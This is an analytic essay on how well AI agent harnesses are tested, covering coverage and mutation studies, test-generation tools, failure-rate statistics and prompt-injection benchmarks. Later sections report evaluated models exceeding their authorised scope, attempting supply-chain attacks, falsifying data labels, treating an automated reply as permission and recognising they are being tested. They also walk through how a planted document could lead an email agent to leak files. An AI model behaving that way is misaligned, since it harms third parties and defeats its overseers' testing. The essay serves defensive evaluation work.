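| RD-Agent | 75 | 21% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | | 49% | 44% | 41% | 34% |

The averages weight every project equally, but the range matters more to someone choosing an agent. Tests for RD-Agent, which automates data-science research, run about 5% of the lines that handle its model's output, while tests for Kimi Code, a coding assistant, run more than 90%.

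The number of tests in a project is a poor guide to its code coverage or mutation score. Browser Use has almost ten times as many tests as SWE-agent, and more tests per thousand lines of code, but its coverage is lower on every measure and its mutation score is about the same.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that LLM-dependent code gets too little testing attention, which is hard to deny for most of these projects. However, their figures don't show that it gets less attention than the rest of the code. LLM-dependent code has lower line coverage than the whole project in eight of the ten agents, but its branch coverage is as high or higher in six and averages 41%, against 37% for the whole project. The simpler reading is that several popular agents have thin tests throughout.

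The mutation scores are the most worrying column because they also reveal weak tests of the code that did run. On average, the tests killed 34% of the mutants. Another 38% were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that some test ran without any test failing. So when the tests ran mutated code, they detected the change only slightly more than half the time. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, since some mutations leave the program's behaviour unchanged and no test can detect them. A score of 100% is therefore not a sensible target, though nobody knows how many of the mutants here were of that kind.

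### Why some suites reach further

All ten projects replace the model with mocks in many of their tests. *Tangent*, a 2026 study by Pan, Stennett and colleagues of how developers test agent applications, had already reported this practice. Mocks alone don't explain the differences, so Xiong and colleagues compared Kimi Code with OpenClaw to look for other causes.

A model's reply passes through several parts of a harness, and each part has requirements for its input. For example, a tool result must carry the identifier of the call it answers, and an approval must arrive after its request. Xiong and colleagues call these requirements contracts. A mock that breaks a contract usually crashes the test early or sends it down an error path, so the code further in never runs.

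Kimi Code has shared helpers that build fake replies with all the fields of a real one. Its scripted models go through valid sequences of steps, and small local servers stand in for the model provider. A developer can test an unusual reply by changing one detail of a valid one. OpenClaw also has plenty of mocks, but its developers built them case by case, so a new test of code deep in the harness requires rebuilding most of the surrounding setup.

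That explanation is plausible, but it rests on two projects. OpenClaw also has about five times as much code as Kimi Code and far more contributors, and either difference could lower coverage by itself.

### Seven hundred decisions, and the mocked policy

Because averages don't show which code the tests skip, Xiong and colleagues drew a random sample of 700 decisions from the LLM-dependent code. Two of them independently labelled what each decision was for and how it worked, and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement). The team then checked which outcomes of each decision the existing tests had produced. The tests had produced every outcome for 179 decisions and only some outcomes for 172. They had never reached the other 349, about half the sample.

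Decisions about tool calls did comparatively well: tests covered every outcome in 63 of 165 cases. These decisions have a limited range of inputs because each tool has a written list of the arguments it takes. Code that coordinates the steps of a task did worst, at 14 of 98, followed by code that recovers from errors, at 9 of 51. Error recovery matters for safety because it determines what a harness does after a refusal or a timed-out approval. Retrying a refused call by another route is a serious fault, and the tests are likely to skip the lines that cause it.

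Policy guards, the decisions that allow or refuse an action under some rule, had the best figure of all: every outcome tested in 15 of 30. This looks like good news for the email agent. The suggested reason for it is less comforting. A policy is often a separate function with a simple answer, so a test can replace the whole function with a mock and have it return whichever answer the test needs:

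```
test "the harness obeys the policy":
    for answer in [ALLOW, REFUSE]:
        policy = mock_policy(always returns answer)
        mail   = fake_mail_server()
        model  = scripted_model([ send_email(to: dana,
                     attachments: ["/project/budget.xlsx"]),
                     "Finished." ])

        Agent(model, mail, policy).run("Send Dana the budget")

        assert (mail.sent is empty) == (answer == REFUSE)
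```

This test produces both outcomes of the decision in the harness, so the decision counts as fully covered, but the rules inside the policy never run. The real policy could accept `/project-old`, or every path on the disk, and the test would still pass.

The test is still good because it establishes that a refusal actually stops the message, which no unit test of the policy function could establish. But developers also need to test whether the policy itself is right. Branch coverage of the guard can reach 100% with tests that show only that the harness obeys the policy, so anyone reading that figure should also ask for the coverage of the policy function, measured with the real function running.

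Xiong and colleagues suggest the mocking as a possible explanation but don't report how many of the 15 guards it applies to. The sample is also small, so with 15 successes out of 30, the true share across these projects could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

### HarnessTester and the bugs it exposed

Code that the tests miss may contain real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which has a language model write tests for LLM-dependent code that the existing suite doesn't run. In each round, it finds a stretch of uncovered code, generates a test for it, runs the test, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. It differs from general test generators in that its prompts contain principles for building valid mocks and that the model can request the definition of any class or function it needs to build one.

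The tool raised line coverage of the LLM-dependent code by about 26 percentage points on average, using a small, cheap model (GPT-5-mini) and a two-hour limit for each project. Coverage of GPT Researcher rose by 69 points. On OpenClaw, the mutation score rose by only 0.39 points, because the tool killed just 185 more of the nearly 47,000 mutants.

Coverage gains would mean little if the new tests exposed no faults, so the team first checked the test generators against 250 bugs that the ten projects had already fixed. All the bugs involved LLM-dependent code, and no test in the project had exposed them at the time. The team gave each generator the functions that the developers later repaired, but withheld the repair and the bug report. A bug counted as found if a generated test failed on the old version, passed on the repaired one, and was confirmed on inspection to have exposed the same fault.

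HarnessTester exposed 43 of the 250. The best general-purpose generators, one for Python and one for TypeScript, exposed two in total. Without its support for contracts, HarnessTester exposed 15, which suggests that valid mocks account for much of the difference. Some tests failed for invalid reasons. In one, the generator mistakenly left a required field out of a tool call and then expected the harness to handle the omission in a way that was never specified.

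Even so, a tool that had been given the places to look missed 207 of the 250 bugs. A stronger model would probably do better. The benchmark leaves out every bug that an ordinary suite had caught, so it can't measure how well ordinary suites catch bugs. The team that designed HarnessTester also designed the benchmark and chose the competitors.

The second check is more persuasive because people outside the research team judged the results. Xiong and colleagues ran the tool on 100 functions from the latest release of each codebase and identified 122 real bugs, 88 of them new. The projects' developers confirmed 69 of the new bugs and had fixed or begun to fix 64 by the time the paper appeared. One was listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities. The model fees cost about $82 in total.

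### A secret in a list of lists

One of the new bugs breaks a rule much like the email agent's "the agent writes no secret to its log". Browser Use can keep a record of its session in a file, including every tool call with its arguments. The user can give it a list of sensitive values, such as an API key, and the harness is meant to replace each of them with a placeholder before it writes the file. Reduced to its essentials, the code did this:

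```
function redact_dict(data):
    for each value in data:
        if value is text:         mask it
        if value is a dictionary: redact_dict(value)
        if value is a list:       redact_list(value)
        otherwise:                leave it alone

function redact_list(items):
    for each item in items:
        if item is text:          mask it
        if item is a dictionary:  redact_dict(item)
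        otherwise:                leave it alone
```

A dictionary here is a set of named values. Suppose the model calls a tool that fills in a table, and the argument `rows` is a list of rows, each of which is a list of cells. One cell contains the secret `token-123`. The harness goes down through the dictionaries until it reaches `rows`, which is a list, so it calls `redact_list`. That function leaves each row alone because a row is neither text nor a dictionary, and the secret goes into the file in plain text.

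Ordinary tests could have run every line and branch of these two functions without exposing the fault. For example, a test on a list containing a piece of text, a dictionary and the number 7 would have run every branch of `redact_list`, because 7 takes the "otherwise" route just as a nested list does. Mutation testing would also have had difficulty exposing the fault, because the function lacked a case and mutation tools alter existing code.

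The generated test that exposed the bug had to build a valid tool call with a nested list, put it inside a valid model output, add that output to a session history, save the history and read the file back. It then checked that the secret was absent and that the placeholder was present. The second check was needed because a file with no record of the tool call would also contain no secret. The general-purpose test generator for Python didn't find the bug, and neither did HarnessTester without its contract support. The project has since changed the code to handle lists nested at any depth.

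The redaction code was short and deterministic, and a programmer could have read it in a minute. Even so, the test depended on a person or a tool coming up with a list inside a list as an input.

The study's ten projects are not a random sample, because all are popular and have test suites that run without trouble. Less popular agents may well be worse tested. On the other hand, the figures may miss some of the checks developers do. For example, they would leave out live-model evaluations that need a paid account, unless the researchers had been able to run them. The source analysis follows explicit connections between statements, so it would presumably lose track of a value that the model writes to a file and the harness reads back later. Xiong and colleagues also point out that artificial faults may not resemble real ones, so they went on to look for real ones.

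### Where developers put their tests

Hasan and colleagues studied the same problem by examining tests. They searched GitHub in June 2025 for agent frameworks and applications built on them, and ended up with 39 frameworks and 439 applications, all in Python. They randomly sampled 759 of the nearly 127,000 test functions, 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and determined by hand which part of the agent each one tested.

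Tools and similar supporting parts accounted for the largest share of the sampled tests, about 30% in frameworks and about 40% in applications. Tests of the model made up about 5% in both, and tests of prompts about 1%. The four most-tested components together account for 65% of tests in frameworks and 76% in applications, so the abstract's figure of more than 70% for tools and workflows alone is too high for frameworks. One of the four components includes guardrails, authentication, timeouts and rate limits, so developers do not neglect the protective parts of their agents.

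Hasan and colleagues call the lack of prompt tests a "critical blind spot", because a change to the prompt or a silent update of the model can alter what the agent does while all the other tests keep passing. The concern is reasonable, but the 1% figure may exaggerate the gap because they counted only functions whose names begin with `test_`, in files named the same way. A nightly script that sends 500 fixed queries to the live agent would count as one test if it followed this naming rule and as none if it didn't. The share of tests also doesn't directly measure coverage, since forty tests of one tool could all run the same ten lines.

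In the same study, between 70% and 80% of the sampled test functions compare a result with an expected value, and fewer than 2% use a second model to judge the answer. In the ten most popular frameworks, 23% of tests assert that the code called a mock in a certain way, compared with 9% in the others. This is the only difference between the two groups that is unlikely to be due to chance. Such assertions are useful, but one like `may_send.was_called` passes even if the harness ignores what `may_send` returns.

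In a broader survey, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and Shin (2026) examined the documentation, code, settings and tests of 157 agent projects. They conclude that current practice gives "only partial protection" against high-risk actions, since projects don't consistently limit what the model can cause on every route by which the agent acts. Code coverage would not reveal this gap, because tests can run every line of five routes even if one of them has no guard.

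### Tests written by coding agents

Coding agents also write tests, but research on those tests mostly concerns general software, so it may not apply to agent harnesses. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that coding agents differ in how often their proposed changes include tests and in how much test code they write for each change. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* reports that GPT-5.2 wrote almost no new tests while repairing faults, yet did about as well as the top-ranking agents, many of which wrote tests as they worked. A large number of new tests in a proposed change is therefore weak evidence that the change is correct.

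Mocks are a particular worry because a test can run with a mock that accepts anything. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compares model-generated mocks and assertions with those that human developers wrote for the same code. It separately examines whether the generated test runs, whether its mocks behave like the developer's, and whether it would still catch a wrong call to the mocked component. An agent that writes a function and its test together can also repeat the same misunderstanding in both, like the programmer who used `inside` in the code and in the oracle. Weak assertions are easy to miss because the lines they fail to check still count as covered. Most coverage tools can at least show a reviewer which changed lines no test runs.

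### Does coverage predict how many faults a suite finds?

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes built 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed. Larger suites had higher coverage and killed more mutants. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended using coverage to find untested code but advised against using it as a target.

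Six years later, Yiqun Chen and colleagues, including Holmes, questioned that comparison in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Developers increase coverage by adding tests, so holding the number of tests fixed removes much of the benefit they were after and compares suites that nobody would build in practice. Chen and colleagues see a suite's size as partly a result of the criterion the developer is trying to meet, rather than a nuisance to control for.

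Coverage is a weak guide to which of two 200-test suites is better, but uncovered code is a good reason for a developer to keep writing tests. Both papers, however, concern the average number of faults that a suite detects, while the manager's question is about one particular fault. A suite that kills 95% of mutants is excellent, but the path through `/project-old` could still be in the remaining 5%.

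SQLite, a small database engine built into most phones and web browsers, shows that software can have full test coverage and still contain bugs. *How SQLite Is Tested* reports that its tests reach 100% branch coverage of the core code. They also meet a stricter standard from aviation software, which requires tests to show that each individual condition in a decision affects the outcome. Few programs have better tests. Yet fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of mutated or malformed inputs, have kept finding bugs in it. The developers say most of these were violated internal assumptions, but a fair number were crashes and a few were wrong answers.

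Full branch coverage means that tests have made each decision go each way at least once. It doesn't show what happens when a decision goes one way after an unusual series of others, with an unusual value in memory. SQLite's developers see a tension between full coverage and resistance to hostile input. A defensive check against something that "can't happen" is a branch that no test can reach, so a team that insists on 100% coverage has a reason to leave such checks out. An agent harness needs these checks. For example, a final `return REFUSE` for a tool that isn't on any list may look unreachable today, but the next release may make it reachable.

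### What low coverage establishes

Coverage is still useful for identifying untested code. Code with high coverage can contain almost any fault, but if no test runs a line, the test results provide no evidence about what that line does. For RD-Agent, passing tests provide no evidence about roughly 95% of the lines that handle the model's output. If a project claims that its tests confirm the agent refuses files outside the project folder, but the coverage report shows that the line returning REFUSE never ran, the claim is false. A coverage tool can produce this report in the time it takes to run the suite.

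HarnessTester's results support using coverage reports to choose what to test. It targeted uncovered code and, using valid inputs and careful assertions, found dozens of bugs that the developers accepted as real.

Mutation testing gives stronger evidence than coverage but takes more computation, because the tool has to run tests again for each mutant. Testing all of OpenClaw's LLM-dependent code this way would require close to 47,000 mutants. A function such as `may_send` would have perhaps twenty, and its unit tests finish in a fraction of a second, so the developer can examine every surviving mutant and add a few by hand that no general tool would produce, such as one with a missing slash.

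## Repeated runs with a live model

The third premise of the argument from passing tests is that behaviour repeats. This is true of deterministic code such as `may_send`, so running its unit test a thousand times proves no more than running it once. The model can behave differently from run to run, so a live-model evaluation that passes once is one sample from many possible runs, and the developer has to work out how much a given number of samples proves.

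### Why the same test passes and fails

The evaluation "sends the latest budget and nothing else" might pass nineteen times out of twenty with no change to the code, because the model's output is partly random. If the model has a 95% chance of naming the April budget and a 5% chance of naming the March one, the agent attaches the wrong file in about one run in twenty. Developers can usually reduce the randomness so that the model nearly always picks the most likely choice. Even then, runs aren't always identical, since small rounding differences on the provider's machines can change which of two almost equally likely choices ranks first. And if users get the agent at its normal setting, the developer has tested a different setting from the one they use.

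Differences between runs grow in long tasks because each output becomes part of the next prompt. If every step has a 99% chance of going the same way as last time, a 50-step run repeats exactly about 60% of the time and a 200-step run about 13% of the time. Violations also become more likely in longer runs. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a forbidden action at each step has an 18% chance of taking at least one in 200 steps, so a low violation rate on short tasks doesn't show that the rate will be low on long ones.

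The model may also change, because many agents call it over the internet and the provider can update it under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, says that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model.

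A scripted model would remove this variation along with the decisions the developer wants to test, so Red Hat advises against mocking the model in behaviour tests.

### How much a clean record proves

Now put Alder's doctored quote in the folder, ask for a summary 300 times, and suppose that the agent never sends out Birch's quote. The agent has some probability p of sending it in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows, so a long clean record makes large values of p implausible. The usual convention is to rule out every value that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper limit:

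```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
        p ≈ 3/n
```

The last line holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 0.99%. If the agent's users start 10,000 such runs a day in total, up to about 100 could still end in a leak.

| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 10,000 runs a day |
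|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 8 | 31% | 3,100 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | one every 100 days |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true failure rate may well be zero. But a clean record is less predictive than it looks. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% is assumed equally likely before testing, the probability that n clean runs will be followed by another n clean runs is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. After 300 clean test runs, an agent would therefore have only a slightly better than even chance of completing the next 300 without a failure, and at 10,000 runs a day it would complete those in 43 minutes.

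Rare failures turn up when testers run enough trials. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had GPT-6 Astra label research data, and the model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

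### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could demonstrate extreme reliability in software before it went into service. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the question arose from aircraft requirements that the chance of failure be less than one in a billion per hour. By the formula above, showing this through testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years, and every correction to the program would restart the count.

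Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined ways to shorten the testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, but they still need far too much testing at this level of reliability. Another approach has separate teams write the same program and lets the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments cannot confirm that independence at such low rates, and when researchers tested separately written programs, the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

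The same objection applies when an agent developer adds a second model to check the first. If the agent leaks in one run in a thousand and the checker misses one leak in a thousand, the combined rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently, and text that misleads one language model may well mislead another.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including good engineering practice. They found that combining all the evidence raises the reliability one can demonstrate, but not by enough, and that nobody had a way to validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. Three years later, in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered a sound demonstration impossible before the software was in use.

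That conclusion applies to extreme requirements, such as those for airliners, and the requirements for an email agent can be less strict. A manager who makes 20 requests each working day might accept one misdirected file per 100,000 requests, or about one in 20 years. About 300,000 clean runs would support that rate, and running them would be expensive but conceivable. But for the agent's supplier, which handles 10,000 requests a day, the same rate means a misdirected file every ten days.

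### What the formula assumes

The limit of 3/n holds only if the runs are independent, the test tasks come from the same distribution as those in use, and the model, prompt and harness stay the same.

Independence fails most often because testers repeat a small number of tasks. If an agent always leaks a file when it gets a certain kind of request, and that kind makes up 1% of what users ask, testing 300 requests drawn at random from real use would miss the fault 5% of the time. Testing 60 such requests five times each, also 300 runs, would miss it 55% of the time. Runs also depend on each other when the agent has a memory, because what it stores in one run can affect later ones. A test that clears the memory before every run can't detect this.

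The mix of tasks changes as people find new uses for an agent, and attackers choose inputs because the developer didn't anticipate them. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the study of falsified labels, Apollo also made 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data could cause. Astra falsified nothing, which by the formula puts the limit at 0.015%. But Gooding reports that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Given this awareness and having only three days to test, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

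To keep everything the same, a strict tester would restart the count after each change to the model, the prompt or the harness. OpenClaw took in roughly 360 commits a day between February and August 2026. Most of them can't have affected any given behaviour, so a developer can reasonably carry some evidence over from one version to the next. The developer has to judge how much, because the formula doesn't cover this.

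Repeating a test also doesn't correct a mistake in the test itself. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well models can break into one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. However, a configuration error had given both models more access at the start than the researchers intended. The 23 successes are strong evidence that these models can take over the network from inside, but they are little evidence of whether the models could get in from outside, and more runs with the same error would not have changed that.

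### Is the new version worse than the old one?

Few developers can run enough trials to show that failures are rarer than one in a million, so many do regression testing instead, which is easier and checks whether the latest change made the agent worse. With a live model, this means comparing failure rates before and after the change.

Red Hat's guide proposes running each fixed query eight times and requiring, for example, an 85% success rate, which means at least seven runs must be correct. Eight runs are much better than one, but still few. An agent that picks the right tool only 70% of the time would pass such a test about one time in four, and an agent that is right 90% of the time would fail it about one time in five. The guide accepts that there will be false failures near the threshold and suggests initially setting thresholds 5% to 10% below the target. That is reasonable for testing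 the choice of a search tool, but not for testing resistance to planted instructions, where even eight clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence.

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay replaces pass and fail with three verdicts. It calculates a Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true pass rates that fit the observed one, and compares the whole interval with the threshold:

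```
function verdict(passes, runs, threshold):
    low, high = wilson_interval(passes, runs)     # 95%
    if low >= threshold:   return PASS
    if high < threshold:   return FAIL
    return INCONCLUSIVE
```

In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the lower end of the interval is about 79%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". After 100 runs the lower end is 83% and the verdict is the same. It becomes a pass only at 200 runs, when the lower end is just above 85%. By the same rule, Red Hat's results of seven out of eight and five out of eight would both be inconclusive.

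When comparing two versions, AgentAssay returns a failure if the drop in the pass rate is unlikely to be chance and is at least as large as a preset margin. It returns a pass only if the drop could easily be chance and there were enough runs to have caught a real one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so a developer can't get a pass by running too few tests. Bhardwaj also corrects for the number of scenarios. Without this correction, a suite of 50 scenarios, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would raise at least one false alarm 92% of the time.

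The obstacle is cost. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, a single check of the suite costs $25,000 to $75,000. Even this may be too low, because his formula for comparing two versions gives about 215 runs of each to detect a drop from 90% to 80%.

Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. Suppose the agent should succeed 90% of the time and a fall to 80% would be unacceptable. A score rises by 0.69 with each failure and falls by 0.12 with each success, because a failure is much stronger evidence of a decline than a success is against it. The agent fails if the score reaches 2.89 and passes if it reaches −2.25, so five straight failures or twenty straight successes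 at the start would end the test. Bhardwaj puts the average at 52 runs for an agent still at 90% and 34 for one that has dropped to 80%, but his formulas give about 54 in both cases. That is still roughly half of what a test with a fixed number of runs would require. AISI's open-source tool optstop works similarly, repeating a test where the result is uncertain and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

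AgentAssay also reduces each run to a "behavioural fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used. In Bhardwaj's experiments, which covered 7,605 runs across five models and three scenarios, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of the changes in behaviour, while comparing pass rates detected none. The gap is large, but Bhardwaj was testing a tool he designed. A changed fingerprint shows only that the agent behaves differently, so someone still has to find out whether the difference matters.

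These methods suit an agent that should usually succeed, but showing that an agent almost never fails still takes millions of runs. If every run is clean, AgentAssay's rule passes an agent at a 99% threshold after 381 runs and at a 99.9999% threshold after about 3.8 million, slightly more than the simpler formula requires because the interval is two-sided. Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents a run. At that price, 3 million runs would cost about $90,000. At $5 to $15 a run, they would cost $15 million to $45 million, and the result would apply to only one version of the agent.

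### Rates from recent tests

Recent tests of OpenAI's models show how much a failure rate can depend on the details of the test. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at AISI, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that gave models a list of the networks they were allowed to attack. Notes from earlier attempts showed that everything so far had failed, and the internet appeared to be reachable. Other language models simulated all the tools and the outside world, so no real system was at risk. The aim was to see how often the model would go outside the exercise and attack an open-source project whose code the target seemed to use. The most severe outcome was an attempt to get malicious code into that project.

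A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times. GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe outcome in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios, so its zero is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, 50 runs without a severe outcome would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6%, which is the rate observed for Sol.

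The rates are much higher or lower under other conditions. AISI had tested Astra earlier with a less realistic simulation, and Gooding gives the counts from OpenAI's system card:

| Conditions for GPT-6 Astra | Runs with an out-of-scope attack | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test, internet access not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12% | Gooding |
| Earlier test, internet access forbidden | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | Gooding |
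| Later test, ten scenarios that had most often led to violations | 26 of 50 | 52% | Souly and colleagues |
| The same ten scenarios with a clearer statement of scope | 4 of 49 | 8% | Souly and colleagues |

The clearer statement added only one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With so few runs, the true rate behind the 8% could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, but even 19% is far below 52%. A developer who rewords an agent's instructions therefore can't assume that a failure rate measured earlier still applies.

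The harness also affected the result. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard reply, telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A harness that replied "no" might have produced a quite different rate.

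Some features of the test raised the measured rates and others lowered them. The researchers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the rates apply to the model and not to the product customers get. But each run was limited to 200 turns, and many ended while the model was still trying to create a false account, so longer runs might have produced more complete attacks. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave the possibility of a simulation as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of its higher rate, but can't say how much.

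OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Gooding reports that, in that test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different situations. A single figure for how often a model exceeds its authority means little without the tasks, the instructions, the harness and the number of runs.

### What a failed test can settle

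One bad run disproves a safety property, so a developer can act on a single violation without knowing exactly how often violations occur. According to the September 2026 Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI gave up its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* gives a less specific reason, that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

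If GPT-6.1 Astra had stayed within scope in every internal run, that would not have settled the matter in the same way. OpenAI would still have had to ask how many runs there were, whether the tasks resembled customers' tasks and whether the model had recognised the test. OpenAI acknowledged in a note added to the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

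Failures don't always stop a release, though. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's card already reported the 60 violations AISI found in 499 runs. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to block what the model might attempt. That is reasonable if those protections work, but then there needs to be evidence that they do.

Developers can also rerun a recorded failure scenario on every new version. OpenAI, for example, tests each new model against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) that worked before. The email agent's developer would keep the file that once caused a leak and test the agent on it several hundred times before each release. If there were no leaks, that would be good evidence that this file no longer works, but the next attacker will probably send a different one.

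## Test inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker

The fourth premise of the argument from passing tests is that the test inputs represent the inputs the agent meets in use. A careful developer can make this roughly true for most of what the email agent reads. She can test the agent on a random sample of a few hundred real requests, letters and spreadsheets, and expect next month's mail to look much the same. The premise fails when someone writes a document to make the agent misbehave. If Alder sends a quote and wants to see Birch's price, Alder won't choose the quote's text at random.

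### Average case and worst case

Let p(x) be the probability that the agent leaks a file in a run where it reads document x. Two different numbers summarise p(x):

```
average case:  the mean of p(x) over the documents the agent normally reads
worst case:    the largest p(x) over all the documents anyone could write
```

A live-model evaluation estimates an average over only the documents in the test, but an attacker needs just one document for which p(x) is high. Suppose a developer runs the agent many times on each of 100 doctored quotes, and it leaks in 1% of the runs. The agent may leak one time in a hundred whichever quote it reads, or it may leak every time on one quote and never on the other 99. In the second case, an attacker who finds that quote can make the agent leak every time. The developer can tell the two cases apart from the results for each quote, but a reader who sees only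 the 1% average can't.

Even if no document works better than any other, the attacker can try again. With a chance p of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each attempt at an attack independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If a developer cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance.

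Sending the manager 100 revised quotes would probably make her suspicious of Alder. But an attacker who doesn't mind which company he robs can send one quote to each of 100 managers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes an attack that takes even less effort, in which a single text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. Attackers can also test their texts on open-source software before sending anything to a real target. Anyone can install OpenClaw, connect it to the model its users favour, and discard the texts that fail.

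Real tries aren't fully independent, so the formula overstates how much success grows with more tries. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, has measured this growth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025, and Anthropic's card gives newer ones. VentureBeat took similar figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The fourth column below applies the formula to the success rate for one try.

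| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries, measured | Repeated tries, if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | Anthropic |

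The gap probably exists because scenarios differ. An agent may give way quickly in some and almost never in others, where further tries achieve little. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer, but the success rate still rose from 4.7% to 63% with repeated tries. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries.

### Fixed attack suites

Most published figures for resistance to prompt injection come from fixed attack suites, collections of planted texts that researchers write once and use on every agent. The best known is AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank, each with its own tools. Every scenario pairs a user's legitimate task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants done. For the email agent, the user's task could be to summarise Alder's offer, and the injection task could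 be to send Alder the quote from Birch.

The tester plants the attack in data that one of the tools returns and runs the agent. A program then checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent carried out the injection task, which is the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent did so. AgentDojo also measures how well the agent does its assigned work, so an agent can't get a good overall result by doing nothing.

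Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which documents a widely used version of the benchmark, calls it a dynamic framework. Anyone can add new attacks, but the included ones are fixed. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *AutoPI* that most reported success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks.

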